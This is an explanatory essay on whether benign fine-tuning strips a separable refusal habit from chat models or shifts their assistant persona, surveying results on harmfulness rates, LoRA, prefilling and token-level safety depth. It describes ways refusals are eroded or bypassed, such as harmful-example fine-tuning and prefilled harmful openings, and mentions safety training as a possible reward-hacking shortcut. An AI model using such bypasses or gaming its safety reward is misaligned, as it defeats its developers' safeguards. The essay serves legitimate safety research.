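# Whether Benign Fine-Tuning Strips Off a Refusal Layer or Shifts an Assistant's Character

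## Aligned chat models and two readings of a lost refusal

A chat model is a large language model that answers people in the role of an assistant and refuses some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a weapon. Companies and researchers often train a finished chat model further for a specific job, such as answering patients' questions or solving school arithmetic. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it is benign when the new data contain nothing harmful and nobody means to weaken the model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that chat models refuse fewer harmful requests even after benign fine-tuning.

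A model's loss of refusals after fine-tuning can be understood in two ways. On the removal reading, fine-tuning disables a thin, separable habit of refusing and leaves the rest of the assistant as it was. On the character reading, it shifts the assistant's whole persona, meaning the stable traits, values and manner of the speaker whose answers the model writes, and refusing is only one of the traits that change. A developer who trains the refusals back in has repaired the model if the removal reading is right, but on the character reading the model could pass every refusal test while the assistant remains different in some other way.

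### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. When given a question, the base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because both follow questions in internet text.

Developers usually turn the base model into an assistant in two further steps. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some of the requests in this training are harmful, and the good answer to these is a refusal, typically a short apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help. The result is the aligned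 model.

An aligned model still only predicts tokens. It answers as the assistant because of the chat template, which puts fixed markers around the user's message, can include a system prompt with standing instructions, and ends with a marker after which the model writes the assistant's turn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any markers, and the model continued it as if it were a line in a programming notebook file.

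Fine-tuning an aligned model mostly repeats the instruction-tuning step on new data. Each example has a prompt x and a target answer y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

which is minus the log-probability of the target answer, added up token by token. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, and generally pulls much harder on the weights. When the data are benign, no harmful request appears anywhere in this sum. The objective neither rewards refusals nor punishes them, so whatever happens to them is a by-product of changes that serve other prompts.

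Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The common method that uses fewer computing resources is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

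### How researchers count lost refusals

Most of the studies use a test set called HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the lists of prohibited uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi and colleagues put each instruction to the model, and GPT-4 then scored the answer from 1 to 5, using the policy, the instruction and a rubric. The harmfulness rate is the share of instructions whose answers score 5. Other papers report much the same measure as the attack success rate, though their judges and thresholds vary. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 330 instructions with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, and counts the answers it labels unsafe. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

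The judges may also be unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, warns that safety judges respond to style and rely on loose proxies, such as whether the answer contains a refusal. These flaws make the true level of harm hard to measure. The bigger problem for choosing between the two readings is that, even with a perfect judge, the harmfulness rate measures only one behaviour. A rise from 5% to 70% would look the same whether fine-tuning removed only refusal or also changed much of the assistant's character.

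### The removal reading and its ancestor

The removal reading comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). In *LIMA*, they proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. To test this, they trained a base model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully curated examples, with no RLHF. Human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant declining something, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was implicit, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned what refusable requests look like but not much judgement, though 30 prompts is a small test.

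If a few examples can teach a model to refuse, it seems natural that a few can make it stop. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea more precise. A language model ends in a single matrix, the linear head, which turns the network's last internal state into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything else in the Llama 2 base model and trained a correction to that matrix to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. On a set of harmful questions, the correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter base model's average harm score from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the chat model's. It recovered much less of the chat model's advantage on school arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14%, compared with 23% for the chat model.

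Safety, at least on that test, is easier to add than reasoning. But I don't think this shows that refusal is separable from other traits, which the removal reading also requires. The same small correction cut toxic output to zero and produced nearly all of the 7-billion model's gain in truthfulness, so several traits changed together. The superficial alignment hypothesis also supports the removal reading less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues wrote and chose their answers for a uniform style, that of a helpful AI assistant, which is close to a persona. Someone could accept that alignment changes a model only superficially and still think that the change gives it a character.

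Guo and colleagues do take a position on this point in their recent version of the removal reading. In their account, the aligned model's internal states mark a request as harmful, and a narrow pathway near the output routes that information to a refusal. They hold that benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves much of the earlier processing intact.

### The character reading

Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to write as many characters during pretraining, because predicting stories, interviews and forum quarrels requires it to represent the people in them. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To work out what training on a prompt x and response y will do, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the pair then makes the Assistant more like that character. This offers an explanation of emergent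 misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, produces broad misconduct.

Developers also shape personas on purpose. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes "character training", a part of post-training that changes the weights to give a model a stable personality and manner. If training puts a persona into the weights, later training can presumably shift it.

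The rule gives a less obvious answer for benign fine-tuning, though. An aligned assistant already gives correct, polite answers to innocent questions, so on its face the character reading predicts that training on such answers should do very little. To explain a lost refusal, its defenders must also claim that the examples suggest a different speaker. They may be right. A dataset of terse answers that never hesitate, ask a clarifying question or add a caution could suit a blunt instruction-follower better than a careful assistant, even though each answer is harmless. But this claim needs testing on each dataset, because otherwise a defender could invent a suitable speaker for any result.

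Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant may not explain everything. Training a model never to produce some kind of content might, they say, add something like a content filter to the simulation, which is close to the removal reading. They also cite work that compares internal features before and after the later training. Nearly all the features carry over from pretraining, but a small share (under 1% in one study) are new, and these often relate to behaviours that include refusal. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no chat template to introduce the Assistant, the model changed the subject every time. This is hard to explain if refusal belongs strictly to the Assistant. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but a filter would also explain the result.

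### Three senses of "shallow"

Researchers on both sides call safety training "shallow", but they mean different things. Some mean that it changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, which is how *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the word. Others mean that a small set of weights, or a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to the next token), controls whether the model refuses. The word can also mean that safety training taught the model to refuse certain requests and changed little else.

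Only shallowness in behaviours amounts to the removal reading, and neither of the other two kinds implies it. If the opening words of an answer determine the rest, they may do so by establishing who is speaking. Marks and colleagues point out that once a reply begins compliantly, the model will treat the Assistant as someone who is complying and continue in that vein. Even if one direction in the activations controls refusal, a single direction can represent a whole character. They also describe work that found a single "toxic persona" feature that strongly influences many kinds of misconduct.

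A small change to a model can affect many of its behaviours. Telling a model to answer as a weary ship's captain takes a few words and alters its tone, its vocabulary and probably its opinions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to measure how small a change is in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to that model's weights. Training on few examples, changing few parameters and writing a good prompt are then three ways to find a short program. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, some programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They also answer the objection that many skills keep improving with far more training, because a short program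 can reach a good score even if the best score takes a long one. But program length measures how much information a change requires, not how many behaviours change together, and refusal was not among their tasks.

A network is a stack of layers that each token passes through in order (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The evidence suggests that the "thin layer" of safety is near the output end of this stack, although the phrase may suggest the input end. Guo and colleagues place the decisive change in the last layers, and the matrix that Chen and colleagues corrected comes after all the layers. The first tokens of an answer are also unrelated to the first layers, since every token passes through the full stack.

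### General forgetting

Both readings could be wrong to treat refusal or the persona as special. Networks trained on new material tend to lose what that material does not rehearse, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues named it as a possible cause of the lost refusals. On this account, the model gets worse at everything it no longer practises, including refusing.

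Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild. That description fits their other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, better than Llama, because Qwen lost under five points while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was 28.0%, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It would be strange to ask about the character of a model in that state, or to say that it had lost only its refusals.

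LoRA separates the loss of refusal from the loss of knowledge more clearly. With 5,000 examples, Llama's attack success rate reached 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell only to 65.3%. General forgetting therefore cannot fully explain the loss of refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly concludes that the safety loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone", but it studied a model trained on ten harmful examples, so its result is weaker evidence about benign data.

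### What each account predicts

The table compares the three accounts. The last column marks the rows where the removal and character readings agree, because evidence on those rows cannot favor one over the other.

| Question | Removal reading | Character reading | General forgetting | Do the two readings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harmless data do damage? | Data that train the model to start answering at once, whatever the voice | Data that a less careful speaker would have written | Any data that do not rehearse refusal, and more with longer training | No |
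| Which other traits change? | None, or very few | Several together, in a pattern that fits one recognisable character | Knowledge and skills of all kinds | No |
| Do the model's activations still mark a request as harmful? | Yes | Yes: a character can know that a request is harmful and help anyway | Less and less | **Yes (shared)** |
| How easily does refusal return? | With a few examples, and alone | With a few examples, and other traits return too | Slowly, as the model relearns | **Yes (shared)** on speed; no on what comes with it |
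| Does restoring the assistant's prompt help? | Yes, if the prompt makes a refusal more likely | Yes, and a prompt that only restores the identity should help too | Little | **Yes (shared)** for a safety prompt; no for identity alone |

Some of the most striking results fit both readings. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples. They infer that the model's internal representations of harm had survived, which seems right, and the result is decent evidence against forgetting. But if the old Assistant is a character, the model can still write it, and ten examples might well be enough to bring it back.

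The row on other traits best distinguishes the two readings, and the early evidence on it leans towards removal. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on school arithmetic. It found modest shifts at small and medium amounts of training, most of them within the margin of error. But these traits are extreme, so an assistant that had only become blunter or more eager to please could score the same as before.

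Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that unsafe behaviour rises much less if developers fine-tune without a safety prompt and then add one at deployment. Defenders of the character reading can say that the prompt brings back the careful assistant, but defenders of the removal reading can answer that fine-tuning affected the model mainly under the prompt used in training, and that a safety prompt pushes the model towards refusing in any case. A test to separate these explanations would ideally use a prompt that restores the assistant's character without mentioning safety.

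## How much refusal is lost after training on harmless data

Qi and colleagues designed their benign experiments to resemble ordinary product work. They trained two chat models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama, pairs 80,000 instructions with images and helps turn a text model into one that also accepts images. To imitate a developer who gives no thought to safety, they searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and deleted the examples that touched on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly.

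They followed the official recipe for full fine-tuning of Llama, with one epoch (a single pass through the data), batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gave them no access to the weights and let them choose only the number of epochs. They again used one. They ran HEx-PHI on each model before and after training.

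| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used that prompt during training and in the tests before and after it, so a change of prompt cannot explain the loss of refusal. Their results may also show the effect near its worst, since Lyu and colleagues later found much less damage when a safety prompt was used only at deployment.

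In the worst case, training on harmless data raised the number of harmful instructions GPT-3.5 Turbo fully answered from about 18 of the 330 to about 105. This is a serious loss of refusal for a developer who did nothing wrong, but a partial one. Training the same model on just ten openly harmful examples raised the number to about 293 (88.8%).

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo seems mostly to have either complied with a request in full or refused it much as before, with few half-answers. Its answers averaged 2.47 on the judge's five-point scale. Without the 31.8% that scored 5, the average is about 1.3, where 1 means that the model declined or changed the subject. This looks more like refusal failing completely on some requests than weakening across all of them, which would presumably produce more vague or partial help. It is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed a refusal layer,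 though, because an assistant whose character had become blunt might also help fully whenever it helped at all.

In both models and with every benign dataset, refusals failed much more often for malware, economic harm (which includes gambling and multi-level marketing), fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories thinly, or that the categories differ in the pretraining text. If coverage was thin, the removal reading explains the pattern simply, because the habit of refusing would fail first where it was weakest. A defender of the character reading could answer that plenty of obliging people would help with a campaign leaflet, and that Meta's policy for Llama 2 has no ban matching OpenAI's on campaigning or economic harm. But that answer doesn't explain the results for malware and fraud,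 which both companies prohibit.

### Partial repair and possible causes

Mixing refusals into the training data reduced the loss of refusal. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) to Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so it had levelled off far above the original 5.5%.

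They found this unsurprising, because the model's original safety came from RLHF and the repair used only supervised examples. That explanation now looks doubtful, because Guo and colleagues fully restored refusals with ten supervised examples. Dilution seems a more likely explanation. Guo and colleagues trained their model on refusals alone, after the harmless data, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on at most 1,000 refusals mixed with 50,000 ordinary answers. The models and judges also differ, so this is a guess.

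Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why harmless data does damage, but tested neither. One is catastrophic forgetting, and the other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on Alpaca or Dolly rewards the model for being useful but never for holding back, so it may upset the original developers' careful balance between the two. This second explanation is a modest version of the character reading, because an assistant that has become more eager to help has changed in character, if only slightly.

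One of Qi and colleagues' side measurements is evidence against simple forgetting. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers to general questions from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after training on Alpaca. After training on 100 harmful examples, it fell only to 7.46, even though it lost far more refusal and its harmfulness rate reached 91.8%. The researchers expected the drop after Alpaca because the original model owed its quality to better instruction data and RLHF.

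If GPT-3.5 Turbo had started to write like Alpaca, its manner may have changed along with the quality of its answers. The study measured only general ability and compliance with harmful requests. It did not test whether the fine-tuned models flattered users more, admitted uncertainty less often or dropped sensible warnings from answers to harmless questions.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

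The size of the loss depends heavily on the learning rate and batch size. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca for the same number of epochs in every run. At the recommended learning rate, cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 23.6%. At a higher learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, the harmfulness rate was 34.2% with a batch size of 128 and 46.4% with a batch size of 16.

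They suggest that large, unstable updates push the model further from its original alignment. Smaller batches also gave the model many more steps in which to drift, since one epoch of 50,000 examples makes about 3,100 updates in batches of 16 but only about 390 in batches of 128. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of unstable updates from the effect of more updates. Guo and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who also attribute much of the loss of alignment to aggressive optimisation settings.

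Both models had lower harmfulness rates after five epochs of training on Alpaca than after one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Llama's went from 16.1% to 16.7% and then 13.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They suggest that the model becomes so specialised that the quality of its harmful answers falls too, so fewer of them score a 5.

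Their own data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with a crude keyword test, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The test ignores answer quality, yet the share it counted as harmful also fell, from 44.6% after one epoch to 37.3% after five. So some refusals, or at least their wording, seem to have come back during training on data that contained no refusals. Neither reading easily explains this, because more training on harmless answers should keep weakening a separable refusal habit, or keep shifting the assistant's character towards that of whoever wrote the answers.

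### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The rise to 75.4% that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much larger and came from much less data. They trained the model on their 100 Alpaca examples five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 updates, whereas Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 16.1% after about 390 updates.

Guo and colleagues used the higher learning rate, 5×10⁻⁵, which by itself had roughly doubled the damage in the 2023 experiments. They also counted every answer their judge labelled unsafe, while Qi and colleagues counted only those with the worst score. Because of these differences, the results don't show that newer models are several times more fragile, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model itself.

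The effect does, however, replicate across datasets, models and safety-training methods. With 100 Dolly examples in place of Alpaca, Llama reached 66.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 73.6%. Guo and colleagues also safety-trained a Llama model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. That model at first refused everything on HEx-PHI, then reached 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

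In another experiment relevant to the idea of a refusal layer, they gave some copies of the chat models extra safety training before the benign training, on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests with explicit refusals. All these copies started at 0%. The Llama copy with 256 extra refusals ended at 85.7%, worse than the 75.4% of the copy without them. If the extra refusals were a separate layer on top of the old ones, one might instead expect benign training to strip them off first and leave the original chat model's refusals underneath. The Llama copy with 10,000 did better, at 59.6%, but still lost most of its refusals in 25 updates. For Qwen, both copies with extra safety training ended slightly worse than the ordinary model.

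So benign training does not remove refusals in the reverse of the order they were added. Guo and colleagues would say that old and new refusals depend on one pathway, which benign training disrupts. Under this explanation, which fits the results, refusal is still separable from the rest of the assistant, but it can no longer be described as a coating over an otherwise intact model.

LoRA complicates the comparison further, because the two studies disagree about it.

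| Study and model | Alpaca training | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | About 50,000 examples, 1 epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% (batches of 128); 23.6% (batches of 16) | 25.2% (batches of 16) |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, 5 epochs | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5 epochs | 6.2% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
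| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 examples, 5 epochs | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, 5 epochs | 7.3% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

In the 2023 results, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar harmfulness rates at equal batch sizes, 25.2% and 23.6%. The gap was wider when batch sizes differed, at 25.2% against 16.1%. Two other methods that train only a small number of added parameters gave rates close to LoRA's, 26.4% and 24.8%. In the 2026 results, LoRA's rates were slightly below the starting point after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, LoRA had lost much of its advantage over full fine-tuning on Llama, but not on Qwen.

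Guo and colleagues think that LoRA protects the model by confining its updates to a few directions, which disturbs the refusal pathway less until enough small disturbances build up. But the model may simply have learned very little, because LoRA's added matrices have a product of zero when training starts, and 100 examples in batches of 32 allow only about 20 updates. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 68.2%, as one would expect if the model had hardly changed. Distinguishing protection from slow learning would require comparing the two methods when they had learned the new task equally well, and Alpaca has no agreed measure of that.

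### Damage beyond refusal

Full fine-tuning on those 100 examples damaged more than Llama's refusals, so a refusal-only account does not fit this model. Besides the drop in its MMLU score, Guo and colleagues recorded a fall from 83.7% to 75.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and from 82.2% to 70.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Fine-tuning may still have removed only refusal in the Qwen copy with 256 extra refusals, because the model lost much more refusal than knowledge. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0% to 72.4%, while its MMLU score fell by only three points.

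These scores provide no evidence that fine-tuning shifts an assistant's character. An assistant could still answer school science questions correctly but become curt or servile, or it could get worse at them and remain courteous. Models that stop refusing but stay competent are useful for testing whether character has shifted, because any further change in them would be hard to attribute to general damage.

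### Safety at the point where a developer would stop

Developers normally fine-tune a model for a particular task and keep the version that performs best on it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety studies should choose models the same way, instead of picking settings more or less arbitrarily. They used LoRA to train four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and on four tasks with answers a program can check, such as school arithmetic. They tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of which parts of the network to adapt, trained each model for five epochs, and tested the version from each epoch on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks.

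On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally got worse in the first epoch or two and then improved, much as it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the last epoch, when task accuracy was usually at its best, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers about as often as before training. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was worse on average. Qwen3-4B started with a harmfulness rate of 27.0% and ended up safer in most cases. After arithmetic training, its most accurate version had a rate of 8.5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

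These results are much milder than the drop to 75.4%, and they probably describe careful commercial use better. They also show that a study that stops after one epoch can measure a model at its worst. But the experiments used only LoRA, so they don't show whether a model would recover in the same way after full fine-tuning.

Some of their apparent losses of safety were measurement errors. ARC, another of the tasks, consists of multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. After training on it, some Qwen models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of those replies unsafe. The most accurate ARC-trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 35.8% for harmfulness, up from 6.8%, but a single letter doesn't help someone who asks for bomb instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent before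 counting them.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on a selection of requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails. In a smaller check by Guo and colleagues, the chat model they tested failed on about 55% of the requests in the StrongReject benchmark before any benign training, although both of their chat models had failed on only 6% or 7% of HEx-PHI. When Qi and colleagues used a different set of harmful requests and the keyword test, Llama's failure rate rose from 0% to 5.2% after training on Alpaca, about a third of the rise on HEx-PHI.

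Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two judges on the models they had trained on Alpaca. One checked whether answers contained harmful content, and the other checked whether the model had complied with the request at all. The second nearly always gave higher numbers, so some answers complied in some sense without being harmful. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. An assistant that stops refusing but answers with general, safe information has kept some of its care. The difference between losing refusals and losing care matters for the character reading, and a single harmfulness rate doesn't show it.

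### The same data in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the training data while keeping its content nearly constant. They had a Google model write 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, using Dolly as a starting point, and checked them by hand for anything related to safety. They then translated the set into eight languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Irish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to train six small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version, repeating each run with three random seeds. They tested each model on the SORRY-Bench requests in both English and the language it was trained on.

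Training increased compliance with harmful requests in some cases and reduced it in others. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, complied with far more harmful requests after training in every language except Irish, often twice as many. English training had almost no effect on the larger Gemma-3-4B. Portuguese training made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. But training in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English, so someone who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

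By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B complied less after training in every language but Chinese. This may not be a gain in safety, since the model also followed fewer innocent instructions, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was partly breaking down. Across the six models, they found no consistent link between changes in compliance and changes in scores on a short version of MMLU. In some models both rose, and in others compliance rose while MMLU scores fell, which is another reason to doubt that forgetting explains the effect.

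Neither of the main readings predicts this variation between languages on its own. The translated answers all have roughly the same voice, so if the model drifts towards the speaker of its training data, it should drift similarly in Portuguese and Danish. The answers also all start straight away on a harmless task, so a habit of refusing should weaken about equally in each language. Both readings therefore need a further assumption about the model before fine-tuning. For example, the original safety training may have been thinner in some languages, or the assistant's character may have been less settled in them.

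### Larger and proprietary models

The three studies from 2026 all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only proprietary model in the experiments above. Guo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the largest models are fragile in the same way.

A test through a company's fine-tuning service may also measure the effect of the company's safeguards. As Qi and colleagues point out, a provider can screen the customer's data, mix in its own safety examples and audit the model before releasing it. An outside researcher who found that refusals survived could not easily tell whether the model itself was robust or the company's safeguards had preserved its refusals.

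## The first tokens of the answer

Qi and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation for the loss of refusals in 2024, as a follow-up to the experiments of 2023. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, and that later fine-tuning easily disturbs them, perhaps even when the new data are benign.

### How far into an answer safety training reaches

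Aligned models refuse in very similar words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". To find out how much safety training had changed beyond these openings, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model. First, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused harmful requests wrote a harmful answer to each of HEx-PHI's 330 instructions. Qi and colleagues then compared the aligned and base models' predictions for the next token at every position in these answers.

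Their measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence at position k:

Dₖ = Σᵥ pₖ(v) · log( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) )

Here pₖ(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v after the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and qₖ(v) is the base model's probability for the same token in the same place. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two ways to begin, and the aligned model starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.2. If the models later give the next word of the harmful answer probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the divergence is only about 0.005.

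For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of an answer for the model and letting it continue. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. When prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%.

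They also tried the reverse, and prefilled the base models with the opening of a refusal.

| Opening written for the model | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7B base | Harmfulness rate, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

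Five words made the Llama base model nearly as safe as the chat model on this test. Pretraining text has many examples of people who apologise, say they cannot do something and then don't do it, so the base model can already continue a refusal. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and just make the opening likely. In the first version of the paper, Qi and colleagues called this a possible "reward hacking scheme", meaning a model could earn the reward for safety without learning much about safety.

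The result is a little weaker than it looks, because the judge scored only harm. A base model that apologised and then changed the subject would count as safe despite being a poor assistant.

### Why the change stays near the start

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin to explain a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, the training almost never penalises what would have followed a harmful opening.

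In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose another theory of why training on a complete refusal, often hundreds of tokens long, mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens. They argue that the base model can already predict the rest. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the next words of a refusal are fairly obvious, and the model learns little from a token it already expects. (This is a different Lyu from the one behind the work on safety prompts.)

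If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position, at the start of training, is smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its weights. With ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.2C, so late positions, which the base model already predicts well, can contribute little to the update, and the opening tokens dominate it. The argument applies to both ordinary supervised training and direct preference optimisation.

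The measurements support a weaker version of this. On 256 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token a much higher probability after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues (2026) treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which holds for any prediction, however uncertain. They acknowledge that their assumption is an idealisation. The general idea still seems right, since expected tokens produce smaller losses, but the theorem doesn't establish how strong the effect is in real models.

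Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute shallow safety training to how gradients are distributed across the answer. They point out that the first tokens influence every later prediction, while a late token affects little beyond its own part of the loss. Both theories are about how safety training becomes shallow, and neither shows by itself that benign fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the model's predictions for those first tokens.

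### Two factors in a harmful answer

To connect token depth with fine-tuning, it helps to split the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into its first token and the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

Qi and colleagues show the danger with an extreme case in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The model never gives the harmful answer, but nothing would stop it if the answer had already begun.

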